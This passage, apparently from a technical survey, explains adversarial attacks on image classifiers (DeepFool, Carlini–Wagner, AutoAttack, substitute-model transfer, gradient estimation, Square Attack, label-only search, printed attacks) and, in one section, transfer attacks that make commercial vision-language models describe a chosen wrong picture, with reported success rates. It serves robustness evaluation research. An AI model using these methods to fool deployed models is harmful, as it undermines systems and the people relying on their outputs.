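The four-pixel classifier from the earlier FGSM example had weights (2, −1, 0.5, 3) and a score of 0.44. The L2 norm of its weights is √14.25 = 3.77, so the boundary is 0.44 / 3.77 = 0.117 away. The perturbation that reaches it is (−0.062, +0.031, −0.015, −0.093). In the L∞ norm, the distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.44 / 6.5 = 0.068. This agrees with the earlier result, where an unclipped FGSM step of 0.07 was just enough to flip the label.

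A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates the network as linear at the current image, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats. For two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. For example, if the score of a one-pixel image is x² − 0.25, the true boundary is at 0.5. Starting from 0.8, the score is 0.39 and the slope is 1.6, so the first step is −0.39 / 1.6 = −0.244. This moves the pixel to 0.556, and the next two steps move it to 0.503 and 0.50001. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, which puts the pixel at 0.494, on the other side.

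With more classes, each wrong class has its own boundary with the current class. The attacker estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the difference between the two classes' scores by the norm of the difference between their gradients, then moves towards the closest one. Each step needs one gradient per class, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues usually needed fewer than three steps. The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, because the boundary that looks nearest from the original image may not be the nearest one.

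On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.19% of the image's own norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. That 25-fold gap overstates DeepFool's advantage. The researchers gave FGSM one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, while DeepFool fitted the size of the perturbation to each image. They also used the L2 norm, which FGSM is not designed to keep small. In the L∞ norm, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

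### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner returned to the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, who combined the size of the perturbation and the loss in one expression. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives their version for the L2 norm and a target class t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(highest score among the other classes − score of t, 0)

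If the true class scores 9 and the target 4, f is 5. While the target has the highest score, f is 0, so further steps only shrink the perturbation. To get a more confident mistake, the attacker can replace the 0 in f with a negative number −κ, which pushes the target's score to κ above the next highest.

The constant c again balances perturbation size against success, but here it multiplies the second term, so a larger c favours success over a small perturbation. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success.

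They use scores instead of the cross-entropy loss because no single c works with cross-entropy for the whole search. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about one millionth on average near the original image, and about a half near the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search therefore makes the loss term far outweigh the size term later.

The pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions, where a pixel far above 1 has a derivative of zero and can't find its way back. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by changing variables. They search over an unrestricted number wᵢ for each pixel and compute the pixel from it:

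xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98.

The attack is slow. When comparing different objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value, though about 1,000 steps usually worked nearly as well. The perturbations are so small that rounding the pixels to whole grey levels can undo them. When that happened, the researchers adjusted single pixels until the attack worked again.

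Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's many-step attack succeeded on every image, showing that the defence didn't work. It had blocked earlier attacks by making the scores so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero, an instance of gradient masking.

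Their comparison with older attacks is below. Each cell has the average size of the successful perturbations on the 0 to 1 scale, followed by the success rate.

| Attack | Norm and goal | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞, random target | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Basic iterative method | L∞, random target | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | L∞, random target | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
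| DeepFool | L2, any wrong label | 2.11 (100%) | 0.85 (100%) | 0.91 (100%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | L2, any wrong label | 1.36 (100%) | 0.17 (100%) | 0.32 (100%) |

FGSM's low success rates are the most striking result, because the researchers let it use the ε that worked best for each image. In the L∞ norm, most of the improvement over FGSM comes from taking many steps. The basic iterative method does almost as well as Carlini and Wagner's attack, and it found smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10 (0.0078 against 0.0092) when any wrong label counted as success. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack outperforms DeepFool by a much clearer margin.

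### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had published many defences that failed when others attacked them. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed the overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss and the habit of testing with PGD alone. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same perturbation budget and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

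**APGD with the cross-entropy loss** is PGD with an automatic step size. The step size starts at 2ε to explore the budget and shrinks later to refine the result. In a run of 100 steps, the program checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, the program halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

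**APGD with a ratio loss** deals with networks whose scores are very large. The loss is the difference of logits ratio (logits are the scores before softmax). For a correctly classified image it is

−(top score − second score) / (top score − third score)

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two highest scores are 6 and 2, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 50 leaves this loss unchanged, but the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that it rounds to 0. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, targeting each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

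Like DeepFool, **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation by treating the boundary as linear. It uses the gradients of the scores, so it can succeed where the gradients of the cross-entropy loss are useless.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image, keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model. It can therefore succeed where the model's scores change too abruptly for gradients to be useful.

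Croce and Hein's results for five defended networks show how much the attacks differ. Figures are accuracies in per cent, at a budget of about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Defended network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, replacement for the cross-entropy loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
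| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

The network in the top row has no accuracy under attack, but a researcher who tested it only with the cross-entropy loss would report 89%. FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all network, whose scores change in jumps, and Square Attack did best there. The combined accuracy is often lower than the accuracy under any single attack because different attacks succeed on different images. The original PGD results for the two networks from Mądry and colleagues were only about one and three percentage points too high.

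Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 defended models, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than accuracy under a PGD test with 180 restarts. The ratio-loss attack was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four component attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four on any model. The other three fell further behind on some models, by up to 89 points for APGD with the cross-entropy loss, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

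AutoAttack needs no tuning because APGD adjusts its own step size and Croce and Hein fixed every other setting at the same values for all datasets and models. The user supplies only the model, the images, the norm and ε. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, since it can still overstate accuracy. For example, when they gave Square Attack more queries and ten restarts on the k-winners-take-all network, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images. Networks with random components need a modified version of AutoAttack that averages several gradients at each point.

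The methods compare as follows. The gradient counts are for one image, with the settings described above.

| Method | Question | Gradient evaluations | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Does one full-size step change the label? | 1 | Overshoots on a curved loss |
| Basic iterative method | Do small steps from the original image change the label? | 10 to 20 | Stops at a low peak near the start |
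| PGD | Do small steps from any of several random starts change it? | 250 with 50 steps and 5 restarts | Unsuitable step size, or a cross-entropy gradient of zero |
| DeepFool | How far away is the nearest boundary? | About 30 for ten classes | Heads for a boundary that is not the nearest |
| Carlini–Wagner | What is the smallest change that gives a chosen label? | Thousands, up to 200,000 | Too slow for large test sets |
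| AutoAttack | Does any of four different attacks change the label? | About 1,900, plus 5,000 queries, if none succeeds | Slow, and unreliable on randomised networks unless modified |

### Stronger attacks since 2020

AutoAttack is still the standard, although several newer attacks do better in some comparisons. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the tool behind RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attack.

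The Margin Decomposition attack is the strongest challenger to AutoAttack. The margin is the highest wrong score minus the true class's score, and on some networks the gradient of one term outweighs the other's and misdirects the search. The attack therefore starts with one term at a time and later uses both. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review combined with a testing toolkit, cites a result in which the attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

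Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, kept this two-stage procedure but replaced the scores with probabilities. They tested their Probability Margin Attack on 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench models and found it stronger than other single attacks. They wanted a faster evaluation because AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train.

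Another option is the Frank–Wolfe attack, which needs no projection because each step moves part of the way towards a point inside the budget and so never leaves it. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) found that the basic version lowered accuracy more than PGD did on all three types of model and both datasets tested. The comparison did not include AutoAttack.

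Some researchers use a version of AutoAttack that takes less compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, which produced accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard. The full version may be unnecessary for undefended networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, uses FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack pushed nearly every undefended model below 10% accuracy, leaving little difference between them to measure.

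## Attacks without access to the model's gradients

A company that sells access to a classifier over the internet usually doesn't release the weights, so an attacker can't compute the input gradient. Customers submit one image per query and get back a label, sometimes with a score for each class. The attacker then has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, called a substitute, and submits the perturbed image to the target classifier. In a query attack, the attacker submits many altered versions of the image to the target and uses the outputs to learn which changes help cause an error.

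### Training a substitute

When Szegedy and colleagues saw perturbations transfer from one network to another, both networks had plenty of labelled training data. A real attacker may have very little. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, managed with 100 to 150 images and the target's own answers. They uploaded MNIST to a company called MetaMind, which trained a digit classifier automatically and let them query it for labels. They never saw its design or its weights. The attack went as follows:

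1. Collect a few images of the right kind. One run started from 150 MNIST test digits, another from 100 digits that the researchers wrote with a laptop trackpad.
2. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel by 0.1, in the direction that raises the substitute's output for the label the target gave.
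5. Add the new images to the set and go back to step 2, for six rounds in all.
6. Run FGSM on the substitute and submit the results to the target.

Step 4 puts the new queries where the substitute's output changes fastest, so their labels help locate the target's boundaries. When the researchers made new images with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. The set doubles every round, so six doublings turn 100 images into 6,400, or 150 into 9,600.

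MetaMind's classifier was 94.97% accurate on clean digits. At ε = 0.3, it misclassified 84.24% of 10,000 attacked digits when the substitute had started from MNIST digits, and 78.72% when it had started from the trackpad digits. This ε is large enough that the changes are plainly visible on MNIST. The two substitutes were only 81% and 67% accurate on clean digits, so an attacker doesn't need a good copy of the target.

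In Papernot and colleagues' tests, attack success varied a lot between substitute designs, although they conclude that the design has a limited effect. Across nine designs at ε = 0.4, between 43% and 76% of the attacked digits fooled a locally trained target. The most successful substitute had the same design as the target.

They also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services, using logistic regression as the substitute. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the attacked digits and Google's 88.94%. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, which probably helped. To keep the number of queries from doubling every round, the researchers generated new images from only 400 randomly selected images per round after the third. This reduced the total for ten rounds from 102,400 queries to 3,600.

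A substitute can also get around gradient masking. FGSM failed when the researchers computed it directly on a network protected by defensive distillation, but it succeeded when they computed it on a substitute, which had ordinary gradients. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the method to targets that have no gradients, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

The next two sections address why separately trained models share so many errors, looking first at their nearly linear behaviour and then at the features they learn.

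### Attacking several substitutes at once

Adversarial examples made on a substitute model don't reliably fool the target. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share that transfer ranges from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. A perturbation may fail because it exploits a peculiarity of the substitute that the target doesn't have. The usual remedy is to attack several substitutes together, for instance by adding up their losses and following the gradient of the total. A change that raises one network's loss but lowers another's then adds little to the total, so the perturbation has to exploit weaknesses that the substitutes share, which the target is more likely to have too.

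*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested whether adversarial images computed on other networks would fool Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. The researchers knew nothing about Clarifai's model or training data. They designed each image to receive a specific wrong label. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content to 57% of the images computed on a single network and 76% of those computed on several networks. It gave a label close to the intended one much less often, for 2% of the single-network images and 18% of the others.

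Another way to improve transfer is to make the substitute misclassify the image with more confidence, which leaves some margin if the target's boundary lies elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner suggest a large κ for this purpose, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) note in *ZOO*, which describes an attack that uses no substitute.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns scores, an attacker can measure its gradient. The method raises one pixel value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

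gᵢ ≈ (loss(x + h·eᵢ) − loss(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is an array with a 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. The estimate is called a finite difference. For the first pixel of the four-pixel classifier used earlier, with h = 0.01, the two losses are 0.4894 and 0.5050, so the estimate is −0.0156 / 0.02 = −0.78. This matches the derivative from backpropagation.

Chen and colleagues used h = 0.0001, which requires precise scores. In the four-pixel example, the two probabilities would differ by only about 0.0001, so a service that rounded to two decimals would almost always return the same number for both.

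The larger problem is cost, because every pixel value needs two queries:

| Image | Pixel values | Queries for one gradient | Queries for 40 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 1,568 | 62,720 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 6,144 | 245,760 |
| Photograph, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 301,056 | 12,042,240 |

At ten milliseconds per query, a single gradient for the largest image would take 50 minutes.

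Chen and colleagues saved queries by updating 128 randomly chosen values at a time instead of estimating the whole gradient first. For large photographs, they also searched for a noise image of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit, which reduced the number of unknowns to 3,072. They point out that rough gradient estimates are good enough, since FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. Their attack succeeded about as often as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, but it took longer.

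Querying the target model directly avoids the drop in success rate that comes with transfer. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports success rates of over 99% for a query attack with full scores and 94% with partial scores, and contrasts these with 18% for targeted transfer to Clarifai. The comparison is loose because the target models were different.

### Random search

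Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, avoids this problem (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, shifting each colour value up or down by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, shifts the whole square by either +ε or −ε from its original values. If this shrinks the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another square.

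Each attempt uses one query, however many pixels the image has. Finite differences need two queries to learn about a single value, while this method uses one to check whether a change to thousands of values helped. On a 224 × 224 photograph, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and each cover 5% of the picture. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, down to 3 pixels wide late in a run of 10,000 queries.

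Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. For a given number of altered pixels, a square fully covers the filter at the most positions. On ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on three undefended ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images, an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and a limit of 10,000 queries. The attack failed on at most 0.3% of the correctly classified images. Successful attacks averaged 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was one query, so the initial stripes alone were usually enough. The L2 version was less efficient, averaging 1,100 queries on Inception v3 with a failure rate of 7.1%.

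Random search can beat white-box attacks when gradients are masked. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ attacks, PGD with 100 restarts and an L2 budget of 2.5 reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 2.4%.

### Searching with labels alone

Some services return only a label. Small changes to a correctly classified image then usually tell the attacker nothing, because the label stays the same. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the target already labels wrongly and move it towards the original. HopSkipJump, which *PopSkipJump* (2021) describes in detail, repeats three steps:

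1. Find the boundary by testing the midpoint between the wrongly labelled image and the original, then halving the remaining interval again and again. Ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its length.
2. Add many tiny random perturbations at the boundary and see which side each one lands on. Averaging them, with a plus sign for a wrong label and a minus sign for the right one, gives an estimate of the direction that leads away from the true class.
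3. Take a step in that direction and return to step 1, which should end closer to the original.

The older Boundary Attack discards random moves that end up on the wrong side of the decision boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) attributes its lower query count to using those moves as well to estimate the direction of the next step.

### Printing and photographing attacked images

In the attacks described so far, the attacker controls the exact pixels that the model receives. An attacker can't do this when the classifier's input comes from a camera. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether perturbations still cause errors after the images are printed and photographed. They computed the perturbations with full access to Inception v3, so the experiment was white-box except for the printer and camera, which they didn't model.

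The researchers printed clean and attacked images side by side on an office printer, with QR codes in the corners of each sheet. They then photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance. A program used the codes to straighten the photos and crop out the images for the classifier. They tested each combination of attack and budget on 102 randomly chosen images.

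The researchers counted the images that the attack had made the network misclassify, and measured how many it classified correctly again in the photo. The table shows the remainder, the percentage of successful attacks that survived:

| Budget, in grey levels out of 255 | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Small steps towards the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87.5 | 59.6 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 13.7 |
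| 4 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 38.9 | 28.3 | 17.9 |

The samples are small, with only about 50 images counting towards the 87.5%, for example. But FGSM did best in the photos at all four budgets. Stepping towards the least likely class was the strongest attack before printing but the weakest in the photos. At a budget of 16, it cut accuracy to 1.0% before printing, but accuracy rose to 60.0% in the photos. Accuracy under FGSM was about 36% both before and after printing.

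Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the kind of perturbation. FGSM's full-size steps make a coarse pattern, while iterated attacks make finer adjustments that depend on exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. Two further results fit this explanation. In a test with 1,000 images, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression, which damage fine detail, undid up to 80% to 90% of the iterated ones. When the researchers printed only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence, survival for the basic iterative method at a budget of 16 fell to 40.0%, apparently because the extra confidence came from details that the camera lost.

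They also showed some printouts to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app mislabelled them. This demonstrated physical transfer, but they did not measure a success rate.

Plain FGSM did worse in a later repeat. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) used six images, budgets from 2 to 16 grey levels and an iPhone. Printing destroyed the perturbations from both ordinary FGSM and ordinary PGD. When the researchers computed the loss from the model's predictions on the actual photos, the same two attacks often reduced accuracy to zero. Six images are too few to overturn the earlier survival rates, but the results suggest that those rates depend heavily on the equipment and the pictures.

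### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text and replies in sentences. It has no fixed list of labels, so researchers have to decide what counts as an error. One option is to ask questions with known answers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran white-box PGD on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two open models, and measured how much their question-answering accuracy fell. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean images, but its accuracy fell less under attack, particularly when larger perturbations were allowed.

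To attack commercial models, researchers mostly rely on transfer. They usually craft the perturbation on an open image encoder such as CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and its matching caption. The attacker chooses a second picture and perturbs the first until the encoder gives both similar numbers. The attack succeeds if the commercial model, when shown the perturbed picture, describes the second one. This is a targeted attack, which is harder than causing just any wrong label.

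*ADVEDM* (2025) tested a transfer attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, using 100 images, four encoders and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Success rates for its two methods were about 20% and 30% lower than when the attacker knew part of the target model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found direct transfer less effective on commercial models, and added several substitute models and randomly varied inputs to strengthen the attack.

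Transfer attacks have since improved a great deal. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three CLIP encoders to perturb 1,000 images, within a budget of 16/255, so that other models would describe each image as if it were a different, chosen picture. The attack matches the chosen picture at several late layers of each encoder, and penalises perturbations that work much better on some encoders than on others. It counted as successful if another language model gave the target's descriptions of the attacked image and the chosen picture a similarity score above 0.5 out of 1. The success rate averaged 77.1% across ten commercial models, with 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. An earlier method, M-Attack, averaged 36.2% using the same encoders.

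The perturbations also lowered the average question-answering accuracy of six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1% on 300 images. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate for descriptions rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) combine transfer with queries. They cover parts of the image with grey patches, ask a model what the image shows, and concentrate the perturbation where covering the image changes the answers most. They report success rates of 97% on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 image pairs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 121 queries per image to the target model. Sending those queries to an open model instead lowered the success rates by only four to six percentage points.

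These rates depend on a lenient threshold of 0.3 for the similarity score. The same attack looks much weaker under stricter ones:

| Similarity needed for success | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The lenient threshold has some support from human judgement. Three people rated 300 answers from the version that doesn't query the target and judged 77.7% of the attacks successful, compared with 79.3% under the automatic score.

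Results from different papers are hard to compare. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured M-Attack at 96% on GPT-5 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Nie and colleagues measured it at 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6. A lower threshold in the first paper could explain its higher figure for GPT-5, but not its lower one for Claude. The papers also used different model versions, substitutes and numbers of images.

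The success rate depends on the perturbation budget as well as the threshold. Across six commercial models, Nie and colleagues measured an average success rate of 81.4% at a budget of 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tried 4/255, where their attack succeeded on 26% of images for GPT-5, 11% for Gemini and 1% for Claude.

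## Why classifiers are fragile: linearity and high dimension

Adversarial attacks work on networks of many designs, and perturbations often transfer from one network to another, which suggests a common cause. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that neural networks were too non-linear, with tiny pockets of error scattered among the correctly classified images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues instead that networks are too linear.

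### The linear explanation

The first premise is about weighted sums. An FGSM step on a linear classifier pushes every term of the score in the same direction, so the total change is

ε · m · n

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixel values. The L∞ norm of the perturbation is ε however large n is. With enough pixels, changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

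For example, a classifier with 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05, might give an image a score of +3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. If we ignore clipping, changing each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. The new score is −0.92 and the probability falls to 0.285, so the label flips. A change of 0.077 per pixel would have been just enough to flip it.

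If the same 784 changes have random signs, each one still moves the score by 0.005, but about half push it up and half push it down. The standard deviation of the total is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, so the probability typically stays between 0.94 and 0.96. Flipping the label would take a shift of 21 standard deviations, which has a probability below 1 in 10⁹⁹. Raising the standard deviation to 3 would require changing every pixel by 2.14, more than twice the range from black to white.

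When the weights are all the same size, an aligned change is √n times as effective as a typical random one. The factor is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. This is why random noise is a poor attack. Training on noisy images also gives little protection against aligned changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on noisy digits, FGSM caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

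The second premise is that modern networks behave almost linearly near an image. Engineers build them that way because it makes them easier to train, but if the explanation is right, it also makes them easier to attack. The most common non-linear step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Older networks used S-shaped functions instead, and their designers tried to keep the inputs in the middle, where the curve is nearly straight.

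### Evidence from other models

FGSM relies on a linear approximation, so its success is evidence for the second premise. The explanation also gives a reason why different models share errors. A perturbation that points roughly along the gradient raises a linear loss, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions instead of isolated pockets. A second model with a similar gradient will then make mistakes in the same regions.

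Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they attacked a maxout network with FGSM and gave the digits it misclassified to two simpler models. A linear softmax classifier assigned the same wrong label as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of that gap arose because the radial basis function network made fewer mistakes. Among the digits that the simpler model also misclassified, agreement with the maxout network was 84.6% for the linear classifier and 54.3% for the radial basis function network.

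As predicted, the linear classifier agrees more often, but the radial basis function network's 54.3% agreement is still far above the 11% expected from random choice among nine wrong labels. The researchers infer that this network is partly linear too. The agreement could also arise because some digits look alike, so any classifier that misreads a damaged 4 is likely to call it a 9. The researchers acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain all the shared errors.

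Radial basis function networks, which had little confidence in their mistakes under FGSM, provide a second test of the linearity explanation. A linear score keeps rising as the input moves in one direction, however far it is from any real image, but these networks become less confident far from real images. The researchers tested classifiers on 10,000 images of pure noise, counting any class probability above 0.5 as an error. The error rate was 98.35% for the maxout network, 59.8% for the linear classifier and 0% for the radial basis function network. These results fit the linearity explanation, although confidence may be low for other reasons in a network that generalises poorly.

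A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of image space and bends at their borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more borders than a random direction does. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion goes too far, because the explanation only needs the slope to stay roughly constant within the perturbation budget, and a path can cross many borders without much change in slope.

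### Does the number of pixels matter?

The 784-pixel calculation starts from a fixed score of +3. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score is itself a weighted sum, so it also grows with the number of pixels. If the image doubles in width and height, to 3,136 pixels, and the weights keep their size, an aligned change of 0.1 per pixel shifts the score by 15.68, but the score itself rises from 3 to 12 (if the classifier has no added constant). The attacker still has to change each pixel by about 0.077 to bring the score to zero.

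They checked this by training linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, once on 28 × 28 digits and once on digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Per pixel, that is about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have about fifty times as many pixels.

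Weights also tend to shrink as inputs are added. Networks usually start training with random weights whose variance is 1/n, so a typical weight is about 1/√n. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, use this scaling. For a change of 0.1 per pixel, the shifts in a single weighted sum compare as follows:

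| Pixel values | Aligned, weights of 0.05 | Random, weights of 0.05 | Aligned, weights of 1/√n | Random, weights of 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 3.92 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 3,072 | 15.4 | 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| 150,528 | 753 | 1.94 | 38.8 | 0.1 |

If the weights shrink as the number of pixels n grows, the shift in the score from an aligned perturbation grows as √n instead of n. Whether extra pixels help the attacker then depends on the image. In an enlarged digit, each new pixel nearly copies its neighbours, so the image's original score grows as fast as the shift. If the new pixels add independent detail, their contributions to the original score mostly cancel, and the shift grows faster than the score.

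### Linear classifiers with and without adversarial examples

Linearity is not enough to cause adversarial examples, even when a classifier has many inputs. Tanay and Griffin showed this with images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on these images learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. The smallest change that alters its classification of a black image turns the black half grey, and a person would also place the resulting image between the two classes.

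One explanation for this fragility is the angle of the decision boundary. Images vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. On MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are nearly always black. If the boundary tilts steeply along a direction with little variation, almost every real image keeps its label, but the boundary now passes close to all of them. In one calculation, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of images, but the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of its original value.

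On the 3s and 7s, the tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting. The tilt is the angle between the classifier's boundary and that of a very simple classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closer. It was about 4° with a strong penalty and 83° with a weak one, and errors on new digits were lowest in between. Preprocessing made an even larger difference. After whitening, which rescales the data to vary equally in all directions, a linear classifier had an error rate of only 1.5%, but a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer.

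Two linear classifiers with similar accuracy can differ enormously in fragility, which the linear explanation does not predict. Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks overfit in a similar way, with a curved boundary that leans towards the data, but they did not test this on a deep network. They also found that a simple penalty on the weights stops helping once the classifier uses rescaled data instead of raw pixels.

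### Nearly everything is near the boundary

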